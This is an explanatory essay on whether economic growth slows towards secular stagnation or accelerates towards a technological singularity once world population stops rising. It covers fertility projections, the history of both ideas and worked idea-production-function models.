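# Secular stagnation or technological singularity: economic growth after world population stops rising

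## What do secular stagnation and technological singularity mean for growth?

Secular stagnation and technological singularity are two opposite futures for the world economy. Under secular stagnation, growth fades towards zero because new ideas come too slowly to sustain it. In a technological singularity, growth accelerates without limit. Two trends have brought these ideas into the same discussion. World population will probably stop growing this century, and in many economic models fewer new people means fewer researchers and fewer new ideas. Meanwhile, artificial intelligence (AI) is taking over part of the work of research and might one day more than make up for the missing researchers.

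### Levels, rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. GDP per person, which is GDP divided by population, is the usual measure of living standards. GDP can rise without making the average person better off, as happens when output and population both grow by 1 percent.

The level of income can keep rising even as its growth rate falls. An economy whose growth slows from 2 percent a year to 0.25 percent still gets richer every year, but much more slowly. Because growth compounds, the difference is easiest to see in the time income takes to double, which is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years for an annual growth rate g.

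| Growth per year | Doubling time | Level after 100 years (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 percent | 278 years | 1.3 |
| 2 percent | 35 years | 7.2 |
| 5 percent | 14 years | about 130 |
| 20 percent | 3.8 years | about 83 million |

The 2 percent row shows about the rate at which income per person has grown in the technologically leading countries since 1900, according to Coefficient Giving's report *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (published under the organisation's former name, Open Philanthropy). At that rate, average income quadruples over a 70-year life, while at 0.25 percent it rises by less than a fifth.

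### What a population plateau does to GDP

Total GDP is population times GDP per person, so for small rates

growth of GDP ≈ growth of population + growth of GDP per person.

The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) that over the last few centuries population had doubled roughly every 70 years and consumption per person roughly every 35. Those rates are about 1 percent and 2 percent a year, so total consumption grew about 3 percent a year. If population stopped growing, total growth would fall to 2 percent, but consumption per person would grow as fast as before.

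US growth shows how much the number of workers can matter. In *Secular Stagnation* (2015), Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, split US GDP growth into growth in hours worked and growth in output per hour. GDP grew 3.01 percent a year from 1972 to 1996 and 1.58 percent a year from 2004 to 2014. Output per hour grew at nearly the same rate in both periods, 1.38 and 1.22 percent, so almost the whole slowdown came from hours. Hours grew more slowly mostly because people left the labour force and partly because the working-age population grew more slowly.

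When population stops growing, total economic growth slows as a matter of arithmetic. This is not very alarming, because a world with a stable population and incomes that double every 35 years would be doing well. A deeper and more contested claim is that a population plateau (world population staying roughly constant after its peak) would also slow growth per person. That claim depends on where growth per person comes from.

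### Ideas and total factor productivity

Part of the growth in output per hour comes from giving each worker more machines and buildings, and part from better schooling. Economists assign the rest to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They calculate TFP growth by subtracting the contributions of extra capital and education from the growth of output per hour. Gordon calls the result the best available measure of the underlying pace of innovation. It is still a rough measure, because it includes every error in the other figures and because GDP misses much of what new products are worth. Gordon notes in *Distinguishing between secular stagnation and slow long-term growth*, a 2014 column, that Henry Ford cut the price of the Model T from $900 in 1910 to $265 in 1923, but cars did not enter the American consumer price index until 1935.

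Many people can use the same idea at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. A tractor can plough only one field at a time, so a thousand farmers need something like a thousand tractors. A recipe for fertiliser needs inventing only once, and then every factory can follow it. A single discovery can therefore raise everyone's income, however many people share it, and each person's income may depend on the total number of people looking for discoveries. If every new idea takes more effort to find than the last, and the number of researchers stops growing, growth in income per person slows.

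### Secular stagnation, from demand to supply

Economists use "secular" to describe trends that outlast the business cycle. Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist and a leading follower of John Maynard Keynes, first used the phrase "secular stagnation" in passing in 1934, according to the historians of economics Backhouse and Boianovsky (2015). He made it famous in his December 1938 presidential address to the American Economic Association, published as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939).

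Population was central to the idea of secular stagnation from the start. The United States had added 16 million people in the 1920s and was adding half that number in the 1930s. Hansen argued that an economy reaches full employment only if businesses invest enough to absorb what people save, and that population growth had been a major source of investment demand because extra people need houses, waterworks and factories. He roughly estimated that population growth accounted for about 60 percent of capital formation in the United States in the late nineteenth century, and about 40 percent in western Europe. The American frontier had also closed, which left only new technology to absorb savings, and he saw too little of it. He expected "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and a hard core of unemployment.

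Hansen was worried about jobs. He thought a stationary population could keep income per person rising as fast as before with only half the usual investment, but that this drop in investment would leave many people out of work. He did remark that population growth had probably sped up technical progress in the nineteenth century, which is close to the modern argument, but he treated it as a side issue.

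Hansen's prediction failed almost at once. War spending cut unemployment from 11 percent in 1940 to close to 1 percent by 1942, as the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers recounts in *Secular Stagnation and Monetary Policy* (2016), and suburban building and a baby boom that nobody had forecast followed the war. Hansen was wrong about technology too. *Secular Stagnation* (2013), a post on the economist Timothy Taylor's blog Conversable Economist, cites the historian Alexander Field's finding that the United States produced at least a third more in 1941 than in 1929, with about the same number of workers and the same capital.

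Summers revived the phrase at an International Monetary Fund conference in November 2013. His version, set out in *Demand Side Secular Stagnation* (2015), is again about weak demand. The interest rate ordinarily balances saving against investment. If people want to save a lot and firms want to invest little, it has to fall, possibly below zero. But central banks cannot push nominal rates much below zero, because savers can always hold cash. Output then drops until people are too poor to save so much, and it can stay there indefinitely. Teulings and Baldwin (2014), introducing a collection of essays on the subject, reported a fairly strong consensus that secular stagnation means that full employment requires negative real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Summers lists slowing population growth among the causes, for much the same reason as Hansen did.

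Gordon disagreed with Summers and argued that the stagnation was on the supply side. In his 2014 column he wrote that the United States was producing nearly as much as it could, but that this potential output was now growing by only 1.4 to 1.6 percent a year. His 2015 figures put TFP growth at 2.01 percent a year from 1920 to 1972 and 0.70 percent from 1972 to 2014, with a brief revival around the turn of the century, when businesses adopted the internet. In 2014 he blamed slow growth on four "headwinds" (demography, education, inequality and public debt) and assumed that innovation would continue at its post-1972 pace, but in 2015 he put more weight on the slowing of the digital revolution.

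Summers replied that a supply problem should have pushed inflation up as output weakened, but inflation had been falling. He added that a long slump shrinks capacity because firms stop investing. Gordon conceded that weak demand and weak supply reinforce each other. Both may well have been right about the decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

Over a century, though, supply must matter more than demand. Gordon cites an estimate that output in late 1938, during the slump Hansen was describing, was 23 percent below potential. That gap, large as it was, equals only about thirteen years of growth at 2 percent. Growth can fade for decades only if the economy's capacity to produce grows more slowly. From here on, therefore, "secular stagnation" means a lasting decline of growth towards zero because new ideas come too slowly, and "weak demand" refers to the older sense. This definition is stricter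 than Gordon's. In *Secular Stagnation on the Supply Side* he applies the term to growth at half its historical pace or less, and his 2014 forecast for American income per person, 0.9 percent a year from 2007 to 2032, would still double incomes in 77 years.

### Singularity, from metaphor to equation

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. In his 1958 obituary *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled von Neumann saying that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea further back, to the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted in 1909 that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at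 the latest.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge turned the remark into a thesis about machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known form in 2005. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but that the next one starts before that happens and climbs more steeply. He expected the singularity, which he understood as a merger of human and machine intelligence, in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini describe the overall pattern in his theory as constant exponential growth. An exponential curve never reaches infinity at any date, so Kurzweil's singularity is a historical event, not a mathematical singularity.

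Economists were slow to take up the idea of a technological singularity. The World Economic Forum's commentary *Why economists and scientists disagree on long-term growth* (2018) still called believers a small but influential "cult". Hanson was an early exception, though his 1998 paper used "singularity" loosely to mean a period of extremely rapid growth. The stricter economic definition requires a little algebra.

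Suppose output grows by a fixed 2 percent a year. It rises for ever and is finite at every date. Now suppose instead that the growth rate is proportional to output, so that an economy twice the size grows twice as fast. With output Y₀ and growth rate g₀ today, output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − g₀t).

If g₀ is 2 percent, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. In year 50 the denominator is zero and output is infinite. This finite-time blow-up is the strict form of a technological singularity. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* sketches a similar path for the actual world economy, with successive doublings taking 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years and the last ending in 2043. Under the wider definition, the growth rate only has to keep rising without bound, which can happen with output still finite at every date.

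A growth acceleration, unlike a singularity, is a lasting rise to a higher, constant growth rate. A rise from 2 to 20 percent a year would transform an economy within a decade or two, but its growth would still be exponential. Writers often blur this difference by using the term "explosive growth". The Coefficient Giving report uses it for growth in gross world product above 30 percent a year, which could occur with either steady exponential growth or a singularity.

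### Sorting the scenarios

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) asked, roughly, whether long-run growth will stay steady, radically increase, or decline back towards zero. The Polish economist Jakub Growiec described secular stagnation and technological singularity as two "polar benchmarks" for the coming decades in *Accelerating Growth in the Future* (2022). His 2023 slides, *Global Growth Perspectives in a World of Digital Innovation and AI*, put growth acceleration between them. Adding growth at the current pace gives a scale with four points.

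| Scenario | Growth of income per person | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secular stagnation | falls towards zero | lengthens without end |
| Growth at the current pace | about 2 percent a year | about 35 years |
| Growth acceleration | rises to, say, 10 or 20 percent and stays there | settles at about 7 or 4 years |
| Technological singularity | keeps rising | shrinks towards zero |

Growiec associates Gordon and the growth theorist Charles Jones with stagnation, and Kurzweil with singularity. He associates Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects delayed benefits from digital technology, with acceleration. Growiec's own forecast depends on how much human work machines can take over.

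Neither end of the axis has to be a forecast. Infinite output is impossible in a finite world, so *Eureka all day long*, an article on AI and growth, concludes that a model that predicts it must go wrong somewhere. But the model need not go wrong early. In the 50-year example above, growth reaches 10 percent in year 40 and 20 percent in year 45. If some scarcity then stopped growth from rising further, it would still have accelerated until then, and the singular equation would have described the first 45 years correctly. The limiting case isolates the mechanism, in which each increase in output speeds up the next, and leaves open what would interrupt it.

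Growth can also fade to zero in very different ways. If the growth rate starts at 2 percent and halves every 35 years, income approaches a ceiling of about 2.7 times today's level. If growth starts at 2 percent and income then rises by the same absolute amount every year, income has no ceiling. The growth rate still falls toward zero, reaching 1 percent after 50 years and 0.5 percent after 150. Both paths count as secular stagnation, but the difference between them matters greatly to later generations.

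In published forecasts, the scenarios given these labels are usually much milder than the limiting cases. *Stagnation or technology shock?*, a Banque de France post by Cette and Lecat (2018), presents two "opposite scenarios" up to 2060. American GDP grows by 1.4 percent a year under secular stagnation and by 3.2 percent under a new technological revolution comparable to electricity. French GDP doubles by 2060 in the first scenario and multiplies by 3.8 in the second, a difference that would decide whether France could comfortably pay for its pensions and its energy transition. Both scenarios are close to the current pace on Growiec's axis.

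## When will world population stop growing?

Nearly all demographers expect world population to peak this century, but their dates for the peak differ by about thirty years and their estimates of the peak population differ by more than a billion people. Few expect population to stay at the peak for long, so the plateau that economists discuss may last only a few decades.

### Fertility, replacement and momentum

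The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if, at each age, she had them at this year's rate for women of that age. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, put the world average at about 5 in 1950 and a little above 2 today. The rate has fallen much faster in some countries, such as Mexico, where it went from about 7 in 1970 to 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*.

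A population replaces itself when each woman has, on average, one daughter who lives long enough to have children of her own. This takes slightly more than two children, because women have more sons than daughters and some girls die young. The replacement rate is about 2.1 in rich countries and higher in countries where more girls die young or where parents abort female fetuses. The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* estimates the world replacement rate by dividing 2.08 (in effect, the births needed for one daughter) by 0.94 (the share of girls who survive), which gives 2.21. It estimates actual world fertility at 2.18, so humanity may already be just below replacement.

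Population can go on rising for decades after fertility falls below replacement. For example, a country might have 20 million children, 20 million adults of childbearing age and 10 million old people, with each generation having 10 percent fewer children than it needs to replace itself. One generation later, the old people have died, the adults have grown old, and the children have grown up and had 18 million children of their own, so the population has risen from 50 to 58 million. It starts to fall only in the next generation, to about 54 million.

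Demographers call this momentum. In *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), the United Nations (UN) expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. It attributes 79 percent of population growth up to 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to today's young age structure. Longer lives add some more. Births therefore peak well before population does. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson, the University of Pennsylvania economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argued that the world has probably already passed "peak child".

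### The main projections

In the standard projection, from *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024), world population grows from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN Population Division still presented that edition as its latest in October 2026.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect a much earlier peak. They split fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950 into a global component and a separate trend for each country. The global component has been falling since 1978, but the country trends now account for most of the decline in fertility. Of these trends, 219 are falling and none is levelling off. The Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News) reported in August 2026 that their model projects a peak of 9.0 billion people in 2056.

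Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, has projected populations further ahead, to 2300. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes his projections, which break down each country's population by age, sex and six levels of education. They extend the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a set of scenarios that climate researchers use.

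| Projection | Peak | After the peak | Method and fertility assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 10.2 billion in 2100 | Middle of many simulated paths; very low fertility partly recovers |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | 9.0 billion, 2056 | decline | Common factor plus country trends, nearly all falling |
| KC, 2026 (middle scenario) | a little over 10 billion, about 2080 | 4.2 billion in 2300 | All countries converge to 1.75 children per woman |

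Other forecasts also put the peak near 2056. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle forecast a peak of 9.7 billion in 2064 in its 2020 paper *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*. A study for the Club of Rome, described in Live Science's *World's population could plummet to 6 billion*, put the peak at 8.6 billion around the middle of the century.

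### Where the thirty-year gap comes from

Part of the dispute is about how many births have already occurred. Many poorer countries register births incompletely, so the UN estimates them from surveys, censuses and models, and these estimates can lag behind a rapid fall. Fernández-Villaverde wrote in *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), that much of the UN's data and many of its forecasts "make little sense". He gives fertility rates of 1.06 for Colombia, 1.44 for Iran and 1.48 for Turkey, all below the American rate.

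Miscounting cannot explain most of the gap, though. The world had about 135 million births in 2022, so if the UN counts 5 percent too many, the error would be roughly 7 million people a year, or some 200 million by the mid-2050s. By then the UN's projection is close to 10 billion, more than half a billion above the rival projection.

The rest must come from assumptions about future fertility. The UN's middle projection assumes that countries with very low fertility will recover part of the way towards replacement. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no basis for this in the data. The disputes over recent and future fertility are connected, because a steeper recent fall also means a steeper trend to project forward.

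The UN has revised its forecasts towards the earlier, lower peak that pessimists expect. Its 2019 revision had population reaching 10.9 billion in 2100 and still growing, according to the data site Voronoi. The 2022 revision forecast a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 revision a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. The UN now gives an 80 percent chance of a peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. A peak before the 2080s therefore looks more likely than not. A peak as early as 2056 is a bolder forecast, because fertility would have to keep falling quickly in sub-Saharan Africa, where birth data are poor.

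### Plateau or decline?

A population that stops growing need not stay constant. If fertility settles at a level F, each generation is F/R times the size of the one before, where R is the replacement rate. With T years between generations, population eventually changes at a rate of about

growth per year ≈ ln(F / R) / T.

Only F = R gives a plateau. The table uses R = 2.1 and T = 30 years.

| Long-run fertility | Change per year | Time for population to halve |
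| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | −0.2 percent | about 425 years |
| 1.75 | −0.6 percent | about 115 years |
| 1.5 | −1.1 percent | about 60 years |
| 1.2 | −1.9 percent | about 37 years |

Geruso and Spears stress that if fertility holds steady at any level below two, the decline "would continue indefinitely". More detailed simulations give similar results to the rough formula. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) follows the UN's projection to 2100 and then lets every country converge to a common fertility rate. At 1.2, the present East Asian average, world population falls below 1 billion in 2340 and below 500 million in 2380. At 1.5, roughly Europe's level, it passes those thresholds in 2400 and 2470.

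Demographers used to expect world population to stabilize largely because they assumed that fertility would settle near replacement. In 2004 the UN published scenarios running to 2300, and the review *Dimensions of global population projections* notes that their long-term fertility rates were all very close to replacement. Eberstadt and Norrick (2026), in *Peak Human Is Coming Sooner Than You Think*, write that demographers assumed for decades that one region after another would converge on a little over two births per woman. They see no sign of such convergence now.

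The decline starts slowly. In KC's middle scenario, population drops by only 2.4 percent between the peak and 2100, then by a further 58 percent over the following two centuries. For economic purposes, population in that scenario can reasonably be treated as flat in the late twenty-first century, but not in the twenty-third. Raftery and Ševčíková's probabilistic projection, which Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* summarises, stays flat for longer, with a median of 11.1 billion people in 2100, 10.4 billion in 2200 and 7.5 billion in 2300.

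The later figures are too uncertain to rely on heavily. KC's four scenarios differ by a factor of 1.6 in 2100 and by a factor of 16 in 2300, when they range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion. Even so, a lasting plateau requires fertility to rise back to replacement and stay there, and the size of the population at that plateau depends heavily on when the rise begins. Spears and colleagues find that population settles at about 8 billion if the rise begins in 2125, but at between 2 and 4 billion if it begins in 2175.

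### Could fertility recover?

Some of today's low fertility is due to women having children later. Postponement lowers the annual rate even if women end up with as many children as their mothers had, and the rate rises again once the postponement stops. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound for this reason, but not much more without a large change in society. Their long-run guesses are near 1 child per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. They think probably only very religious societies will sustain 1.8, which is still below replacement.

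Cohort fertility, the number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives, avoids the timing problem. Geruso and Spears report that cohort fertility has not rebounded where it has fallen low. This is the best evidence against a recovery, although few countries have had low cohort fertility for more than a generation or two.

Fertility seems to stop falling in the most developed countries, but it does not rise again. Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari claimed in 2009, using data from 2005, that it does rise at very high levels of development. *Replacement Fertility* (2024) revisits their analysis with data from 2019 and finds that the rise has vanished.

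Governments have also tried paying people to have children. The Czech Republic began giving parents about $10,000 per child in the mid-2000s, and births rose, according to The Blaze's *Lancet study reveals fertility is plummeting globally*. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion (US$5.5 billion) to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, yet its fertility fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Annual figures can overstate the effect of such policies, because a bonus may persuade couples to have a planned child sooner, which raises this year's births and lowers those of later years. Geruso and Spears conclude that pronatal policies can have large effects on annual data without much changing the total number of children women have. The *Lancet* study that The Blaze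 quotes forecasts world fertility well below replacement up to 2100, even under optimistic assumptions about policy.

There is also no obvious mechanism to stop fertility at 2.1 on the way up or down. A housing shortage rewards builders by raising prices, but a shortage of future workers does not reward parents in the same way. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life, with its large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Small changes in family size add up quickly, since a generation's fertility falls from 1.8 to 1.3 if every second woman has one child fewer. Lutz and colleagues suggested in 2006 that low fertility may also reinforce itself, because a society can get stuck in a "low fertility trap" once its norms, jobs and public services have adapted to small families.

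Selection is a more serious reason to expect an eventual rebound. Pannell Discussions' *World population beyond 2100* (2024) points out that any group able to keep its fertility relatively high could come to dominate the world's population. The high fertility could come from a religious culture or an inherited desire for children. Suppose 1 percent of people belong to a group that has four children per woman, while everyone else has 1.5. If all the group's children stay in it, the world's generations shrink for about 120 years, to 39 percent of the first generation's size, and then grow. If 30 percent of the group's children leave in every generation and adopt the majority's habits, the low point comes after about 210 years, at 24 percent.

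So selection could reverse the decline, but probably not soon, and only if the group's own fertility stays high. Recent experience is discouraging. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), which reprints the abstract of *Terra Incognita*, most of the recent fall has come from poor and middle-income countries and from women with less money and schooling, the groups that used to have the largest families. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick acknowledge that AI or a change in the composition of the population could overturn their forecast. Raftery and Ševčíková, cited by Spears and colleagues, estimate a 90 percent chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2250. For the next century or so, the period that matters most for the growth debate, persistent low fertility is the safer assumption.

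### Whose population matters for ideas

World population is only a rough guide to the number of people looking for new ideas, because a few rich countries and China do most of the world's research, and their populations peak at different times from the world's. Japan's population peaked in 2010 and China's in 2021, according to Voronoi's *When the World's 40 Most Populous Countries Will Hit Peak Population* (2025), while immigration should keep the United States growing throughout the century. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) reports that the UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100. In *The Debate over Falling Fertility*, Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner (2025) expect significant declines across East Asia, Europe and Russia within 25 years. South Korea, which also spends heavily on research, had a fertility rate of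 0.72 in 2023.

Everyone can use a new idea, so a shrinking China could slow growth elsewhere even while world population is still rising. Rising education works in the opposite direction. IIASA researchers weight people by their schooling and calculate how many people with the world-average human capital of 2015 could produce as much as the actual population. IIASA's *Human capital growth persists with upcoming population decline* projects that this number will keep growing after the population starts to fall. The supply of potential researchers could therefore peak later than world population if people in the countries still growing get the schooling and the jobs to do research.

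## Why would growth slow once population stops rising?

If ideas get harder to find, growth in income per person slows toward zero once population stops rising, although income itself keeps increasing without limit. If population shrinks instead, income per person approaches a ceiling. Both results follow from an equation that growth theorists call the idea production function.

### The idea production function

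Let A be the stock of ideas and N the number of people looking for new ones. Then

growth of A = α N^λ A^(−β).

The constant α sets how productive research is overall, and λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make A grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they make it grow only 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given number of researchers can produce to an eighth.

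Income per person is proportional to A^σ, where A is the stock of ideas. Because ideas are nonrival, income per person depends on the total number of ideas rather than the number per person. Economists can't count ideas directly, so they usually set σ to 1, which makes A equal to total factor productivity (TFP).

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, applies this equation to a simple economy with no machines or buildings. Everyone works and occasionally has a useful idea on the job, so N is the whole population. Assuming instead that a fixed share of people are full-time researchers would give the same equation with a different α. Jones takes his values for β and λ from case studies of research productivity by the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found β to be about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 0.75.

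### While population grows

For A to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant, which means that N^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. If population grows at rate n, N^λ grows at λn. A^β grows β times as fast as A does. Setting the two equal gives

steady growth of A = λn / β.

Long-run growth is therefore proportional to population growth. With n at 1 percent, λ at 1 and β at 3, ideas and income per person grow by a third of a percent a year. If population growth falls to zero, so does long-run growth in income per person.

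A third of a percent is well below the 1 percent TFP growth that Jones uses as his starting point. With β at 3, research input would have to rise by 3 percent a year to sustain 1 percent growth, and population has not grown that fast. Jones attributes the difference to temporary sources of twentieth-century growth that his model omits, such as rising education and a better allocation of people and capital. If so, growth would slow somewhat even if population kept rising.

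Saving more, or moving more people into research, does not change the long-run growth rate. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) confirm this in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, using a fuller model with physical capital and research spending, where research efficiency, saving and the share of resources going to research all affect the level of income. These factors can speed up growth for a long while, but the eventual growth rate depends on population growth and on the exponents of the idea production function. Economists call such models semi-endogenous.

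In fully endogenous models β is 0, so past discoveries do not make new ones harder. Growth of A is then αN^λ, which depends on the size of the population. If the population keeps growing, growth of A accelerates for ever, which is a singularity in the wider sense. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, call this implication implausible.

### When population is constant

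The plateau case is easiest to solve by following A^β instead of A. Since A^β grows β times as fast as A, its increase in a year is

β × αN^λA^(−β) × A^β = βαN^λ.

The terms in A cancel. With a constant population, A^β therefore rises by the same amount every year. If g is the growth rate at the start of the plateau, then t years later

A(t) = A(0) (1 + βgt)^(1/β), and growth of A = g / (1 + βgt).

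If β is 3 and growth starts at 1 percent, it falls to 0.4 percent after 50 years and 0.25 percent after 100 years, when income is about 1.6 times today's level. Steady growth of 1 percent would have raised income to 2.7 times today's level by then.

A has no ceiling, because the expression in brackets increases forever, but its growth becomes very slow. Doubling A requires raising A³ eightfold, which takes 233 years, and doubling it again takes almost 1,900 more. With β at 2, the two doublings take 150 and 600 years. The starting growth rate soon stops mattering much, since growth approaches 1/(βt) regardless. With β at 3, an economy that started at 2 percent growth would be growing at 0.29 percent after a century, compared with 0.25 percent for one that started at 1 percent.

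With a constant population, income can keep rising along a range of paths, depending on β. If β is 1, income rises by the same absolute amount every year. If β is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get bigger, though too slowly to keep the growth rate constant. If β is above 1, as Jones assumes, the yearly gains shrink but never stop. Groth and his co-authors studied these paths because other economists had dismissed them. They quote one who wrote that development "grinds to a halt" without a large enough benefit from past ideas.

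If β is exactly 0, the plateau does not slow growth, because the same number of researchers keeps producing the same growth rate. Groth and colleagues regard this as a knife-edge assumption, since any β above zero makes growth fade eventually. With a very small β, however, growth would fade slowly. If β were 0.1 and growth started at 1 percent, it would still be 0.9 percent after a century.

If β is negative, each idea makes the next one easier to find, and the same formula yields a singularity. With a constant number of researchers, A becomes infinite after 1/(−βg) years, which is 50 years if β is −1 and g is 2 percent. So when research input is constant, a positive β leads to secular stagnation, a β of zero to steady exponential growth, and a negative β to a singularity.

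Groth and colleagues also fitted their curve to income per person in rich countries after 1950. They estimated β at 0.17 for the United Kingdom and 1.43 for Germany, where fitted growth started at 12.4 percent in 1951. The fit was close, but it is weak evidence about ideas because a country recovering from a war also grows fast at first and then slows. The economists say they have not ruled out a transition to steady exponential growth.

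### Does the plateau really have no ceiling?

Continued income growth after population stops rising depends on two assumptions. The first is that people never stop looking for ideas. In Jones's model they cannot stop, because they come up with ideas in the course of ordinary work. In the model of Groth and colleagues, a planner divides people's time between research and producing goods. If the planner discounts the welfare of later generations at a constant rate, research eventually yields too little to be worth doing, so everyone moves into production and income stops rising. If the planner gives all generations equal weight, research continues and growth slows but never stops.

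The other assumption is that ideas, once found, stay in use. Le Van and colleagues let part of the stock of knowledge become obsolete each period, and in their model a constant population then supports only a constant level of knowledge. Even if only 0.1 percent of A disappeared each year, with β at 3 and net growth starting at 1 percent, growth would end once A reached 2.2 times its present level, because new ideas would then only balance the losses.

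Small, isolated societies have lost technologies. Jones cites Michael Kremer's account of Tasmania, where the stock of technology declined over thousands of years, and of nearby Flinders Island, whose small population died out. Kremer thought such losses were probably of limited importance for the world as a whole. That seems right for a world of several billion people with cheap ways to store information, but less certain for one whose population has been falling for centuries.

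### When population declines

Because A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to N^λ, its level at any date depends on all the research people have done by then. A constant population does 100 years' worth of research, measured at today's rate, every century without end. If population instead falls by a fraction η every year forever, research input falls at the rate λη, and all future research adds up to only 1/(λη) years' worth. With λ at 1 and a decline of 1 percent a year, that total is 100 years' worth, so technology never advances further than it would in a century with a constant population.

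Income therefore approaches a ceiling. With σ at 1, its ratio to today's income is

(1 + βg / λη)^(1/β).

Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. With initial growth of 1 percent and population falling by 1 percent a year, he puts the ceiling on income at 60 percent above its current level if β is 3, and 90 percent above if β is 2.

In fully endogenous models, where β is 0, growth is proportional to population, so it fades as population shrinks. Income then approaches e^(g/η) times its present level, which is 2.7 times in Jones's example. The two kinds of model give opposite results when population plateaus. In both, growth ends if population declines forever, though incomes reach different levels first.

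The ceiling depends strongly on how fast population falls. This table extends Jones's calculation to other rates, still starting from growth of 1 percent. Declines of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent a year correspond to about 1.8, 1.55 and 1.15 children per woman, by the rough formula for long-run fertility.

| Population decline per year | Ceiling, β = 3, λ = 1 (today = 1) | Ceiling, β = 2, λ = 0.75 | Ceiling, β = 0, λ = 1 |
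| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plateau) | none | none | none |
| 0.5 percent | 1.9 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 percent | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

At a rapid decline of 2 percent, β hardly matters, because population disappears before the growing difficulty of research has much effect.

Jones also gives half-lives, the time A takes to cover half the distance to its ceiling. He reports 85 to 133 years for the semi-endogenous cases and about 250 years when β is 0. But the formulas in his appendix give these figures for a population falling by 0.5 percent a year, while his ceilings assume a 1 percent decline. At 1 percent, the same formulas give 49 to 73 years for the semi-endogenous cases and 97 years when β is 0, so stagnation would arrive considerably sooner than the published half-lives imply.

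### How much of the slowdown comes from population?

The next table compares three populations that start from the same point, with β at 3, λ at 1 and initial growth of 1 percent.

| Population | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Income after 100 years (today = 1) | Very long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows 1 percent a year | 0.56 percent | 0.44 percent | 1.8 | growth settles at 0.33 percent |
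| Constant | 0.40 percent | 0.25 percent | 1.6 | growth fades, no ceiling |
| Falls 1 percent a year | 0.28 percent | 0.13 percent | 1.4 | ceiling at 1.6 |

Most of the slowdown in the first century would happen even if population kept rising. If population grows by 1 percent a year, which is too slow to offset a β of 3, economic growth still falls from 1 percent to 0.44 percent. If population plateaus instead, economic growth falls by another 0.19 percentage points. About three quarters of the total slowdown therefore comes from ideas getting harder to find while research input grows more slowly than it used to, and about a quarter comes from the end of population growth.

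Over several centuries, population matters much more. After 200 years, income is 2.7 times its starting level with the growing population, 1.9 times with the constant one and 1.5 times with the shrinking one. By then, income is still growing at a steady rate only with the growing population.

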